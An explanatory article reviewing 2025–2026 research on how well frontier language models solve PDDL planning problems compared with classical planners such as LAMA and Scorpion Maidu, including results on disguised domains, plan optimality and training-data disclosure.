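Until recently, general-purpose language models planned much worse than classical planners. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from five competition domains. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, running a LAMA configuration for up to ten minutes per problem, solved all but two.

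Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, who also wrote the paper on model-written heuristics, then ran a harder comparison with newer models. The first version of their paper, from November 2025, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The 2026 revision, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added two later Gemini models, one of which solved more problems than any of the planners.

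### 360 new problems

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. The problems were as large as those in the competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and up to 470 passengers in Miconic, an elevator domain. Each model received the PDDL, one solved example from each of two other domains, and a short checklist. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not run a planner or its own search program. The validator VAL checked the plans.

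The planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Besides LAMA, they were Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which won the competition's 2023 tracks for satisficing planning and for fast planning. The table shows how many problems each solved:

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu | DecStar | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 21 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
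| Childsnack | 44 | 38 | 23 | 31 | 18 |
| Floortile | 25 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 14 | 31 | 28 | 34 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 15 | 22 | 17 | 21 |
| Spanner | 45 | 45 | 30 | 38 | 15 |
| Transport | 30 | 27 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| All 360 | 245 | 205 | 234 | 227 | 204 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead depends on two domains, Spanner and Childsnack, where a kitchen makes sandwiches for children with allergies. Without them, Scorpion Maidu would lead 181 to 156. Plans in both domains repeat the same few actions many times, which suits language models.

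Spanner is also hard for planners that use delete relaxation. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners along the way, and tightens nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once, so anyone who reads the rules can see that the worker should take every spanner. But in the relaxed problem a used spanner stays usable, so one is enough for all the nuts, and the heuristic gives no reason to pick up a second. By the time the worker needs another, they can't go back for it.

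In Miconic, by contrast, all three planners solved every problem, while the models failed on nine or ten. The elevator can simply serve passengers one at a time, with at most four actions each, so the length of the plans is the more likely cause of the failures. A problem with 470 passengers could take 1,880 actions. Even so, GPT-5 wrote one valid plan with 1,729 steps. If errors were independent, a model would need an error rate of about 1 in 2,500 per step to have a 50% chance of writing a plan that long correctly.

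The scores are close, which matters more than the exact ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more of the 360 problems than Scorpion Maidu, with one attempt per problem. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253, though nobody would know in advance which one to choose. The improvement over earlier language models is much larger. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

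### Domains in disguise

Corrêa and colleagues also obfuscated the domains by replacing every name with a random string. The planners solved as many problems as before, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 245 to 231, GPT-5's from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning on the obfuscated problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen2 had solved no problems in a similar test.

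Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In the four domains it didn't recognise, its total fell from 141 to 134, so its success can't depend only on recognising familiar domains.

Its total in the four recognised domains also fell by seven, from 104 to 97, so recognition gave no visible advantage. Recognition may still have helped, because these four domains could be harder without names. GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved problems in them, compared with 17% in the other four.

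A model can also undo a disguise when asked. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini translated the names in a disguised domain back into ordinary ones, and its success rate rose from 60% to 98%. The translation worked less well in Blocksworld. So a model that fails on disguised problems may be able to plan but have trouble reading the rules.

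Partly disguising a domain also lowers performance somewhat. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed progressively more of Blocksworld's predicates. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with none renamed to 40.0% with all renamed, as the model wrote more malformed and illegal actions. It never declined to give a plan.

### Short plans for tall towers

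The comparison with planners counted any valid plan as a success. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by first putting every block on the table, which is simple but wastes moves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plans.

They used Blocksworld problems whose shortest plans they could calculate. In the main tests, each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions, and the goal is to stack these blocks into a new tower. If T is the set of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b, the shortest plan has

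Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

steps, where the sum runs over the blocks in T. In one 50-block problem, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the plan takes 2·10 + 2 = 22 steps.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some Blocksworld problems with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25, and A* with LM-cut solved none of the problems. But the planners had only 60 seconds per problem. The problems also contain none of the overlapping deadlocks that make optimal Blocksworld hard, so a program of a few lines could solve them all by uncovering each goal block and then building the tower.

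Bohnet and colleagues write that the model follows the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision", which overstates their results. In the series with a growing number of goal blocks, about 58% of its plans were valid and 21% were optimal. When each tower held two goal blocks, the share of optimal plans fell to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than optimal. The model had found a good way to break up one kind of problem, but that method only partly carried over to a slightly harder kind.

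The experiment suggests how Gemini avoids the difficulty in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, where the first token was the hard one to predict. Its summarised reasoning lists the blocks above each goal block before giving the plan. On problems it solved, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan. At that rate, a plan of about 1,400 steps would use up 65,536 tokens, and many of its failures came near the upper end of the token range.

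Smaller models remain much weaker. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved at most 20% of the 30-block problems when they wrote the plans themselves. Gemini 3 Flash made no mistakes with up to 100 blocks when it only had to write the PDDL problem.

### Two planning abilities

A success rate for whole plans doesn't show which parts of planning are hard for a model. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about separate parts of planning, such as which actions are legal now or which facts could ever become true. The models answered directly, reasoned in writing, or, in most cases, also recorded a search in files.

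The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted best with two abilities. The probability of a correct answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's demands on them, and σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, a strength can't make up for a weakness. With factors of 0.9 and 0.2, the model is right only 18% of the time.

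The first ability, *operational reasoning*, is working out whether an action is legal and what state it leads to. It improved with model size and written reasoning. The second, *structural enumeration*, is working out what is reachable and which facts are landmarks, like those that LAMA counts. It hardly improved with either.

To test this interpretation, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B the results of a complete enumeration. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When it had to write its own program for the enumeration, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the programs were wrong. Providing the enumeration results raised accuracy on reachable actions only from 6.9% to 10.0% and did not improve it on landmarks, so the support for the interpretation comes mainly from questions about reachable facts.

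The finding may not extend to the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more Floortile problems than any of the three planners, even though Floortile has dead ends. It did worse than all three in Sokoban, which also has dead ends.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable PDDL test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of 2026. The closest result for a recent model comes from *MindTopo* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles. GPT-6 Astra had the highest planning average, 49.8%, and scored 81.9% on the easy level, where people scored 99.9%. Spatial puzzles are too different from PDDL problems for these scores to predict how GPT-6 Astra would compare with LAMA.

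### What developers disclose

Developers publish too little about their training data to show whether plans from classical planners contributed to these results. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions reinforcement learning with "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". Gemini 3.1 Pro builds on that model, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers both models, lists broad categories such as web documents, code and synthetic data, but not planning problems.

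OpenAI describes GPT-5's training in similarly general terms, as "diverse datasets" followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) adds that specialised models generated examples for reasoning and coding, among other things, but it doesn't mention planners either.

EU law requires public summaries of training data, but AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that no developer had named the websites it crawls. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* is more detailed, describing reinforcement learning for the open model Nemotron 3 Super in 21 environments that cover mathematics, code, puzzles and other areas. Classical planning isn't listed, though some of the puzzles may resemble it.

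The models' training data probably includes some plans from classical planners, because researchers post PDDL files and solutions on public websites. Gemini recognized four disguised domains, which shows that its training data covered those domains, but not that it learned to plan from solutions to them. Google DeepMind researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S on Fast Downward's plans in 2024, but this was an experiment, and Google hasn't said that it used such data for its released models.

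### Choosing a teacher

Developers can now generate training plans with a frontier model instead of a planner and use VAL to discard the invalid ones. In the Spanner domain, LAMA solved 15 of the 45 problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them.

The main drawback is cost. Corrêa and colleagues report that the planners typically solve a problem within seconds on one core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. At 47 reasoning tokens per step, 20,000 problems with 300-step plans would take about 280 million tokens. A large company may be able to afford that, but a planner can produce plans for the problems it is good at for far less money.

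Some labels, such as Pisano and Navigli's grades for single actions, also need a guarantee that a language model can't give. If the problem is small enough, A* can prove that an action belongs to an optimal plan, and an exhaustive search can prove that an action makes the goal unreachable. A language model's failure to find a plan, or a shorter one, doesn't prove that none exists.

Planners can supply training labels other than plans. On small problems, a program can list every reachable state and so answer the reachability questions that were hard for Huang and colleagues' models. A heuristic can also sort problems by difficulty before anyone solves them. Debnath and colleagues found that HSP's additive heuristic ranked problems in nearly the same order as their shortest plan lengths, with an average correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.66 for counting the objects. They tested this only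 on problems with shortest plans of up to 12 steps, far shorter than the plans that frontier models can now write.
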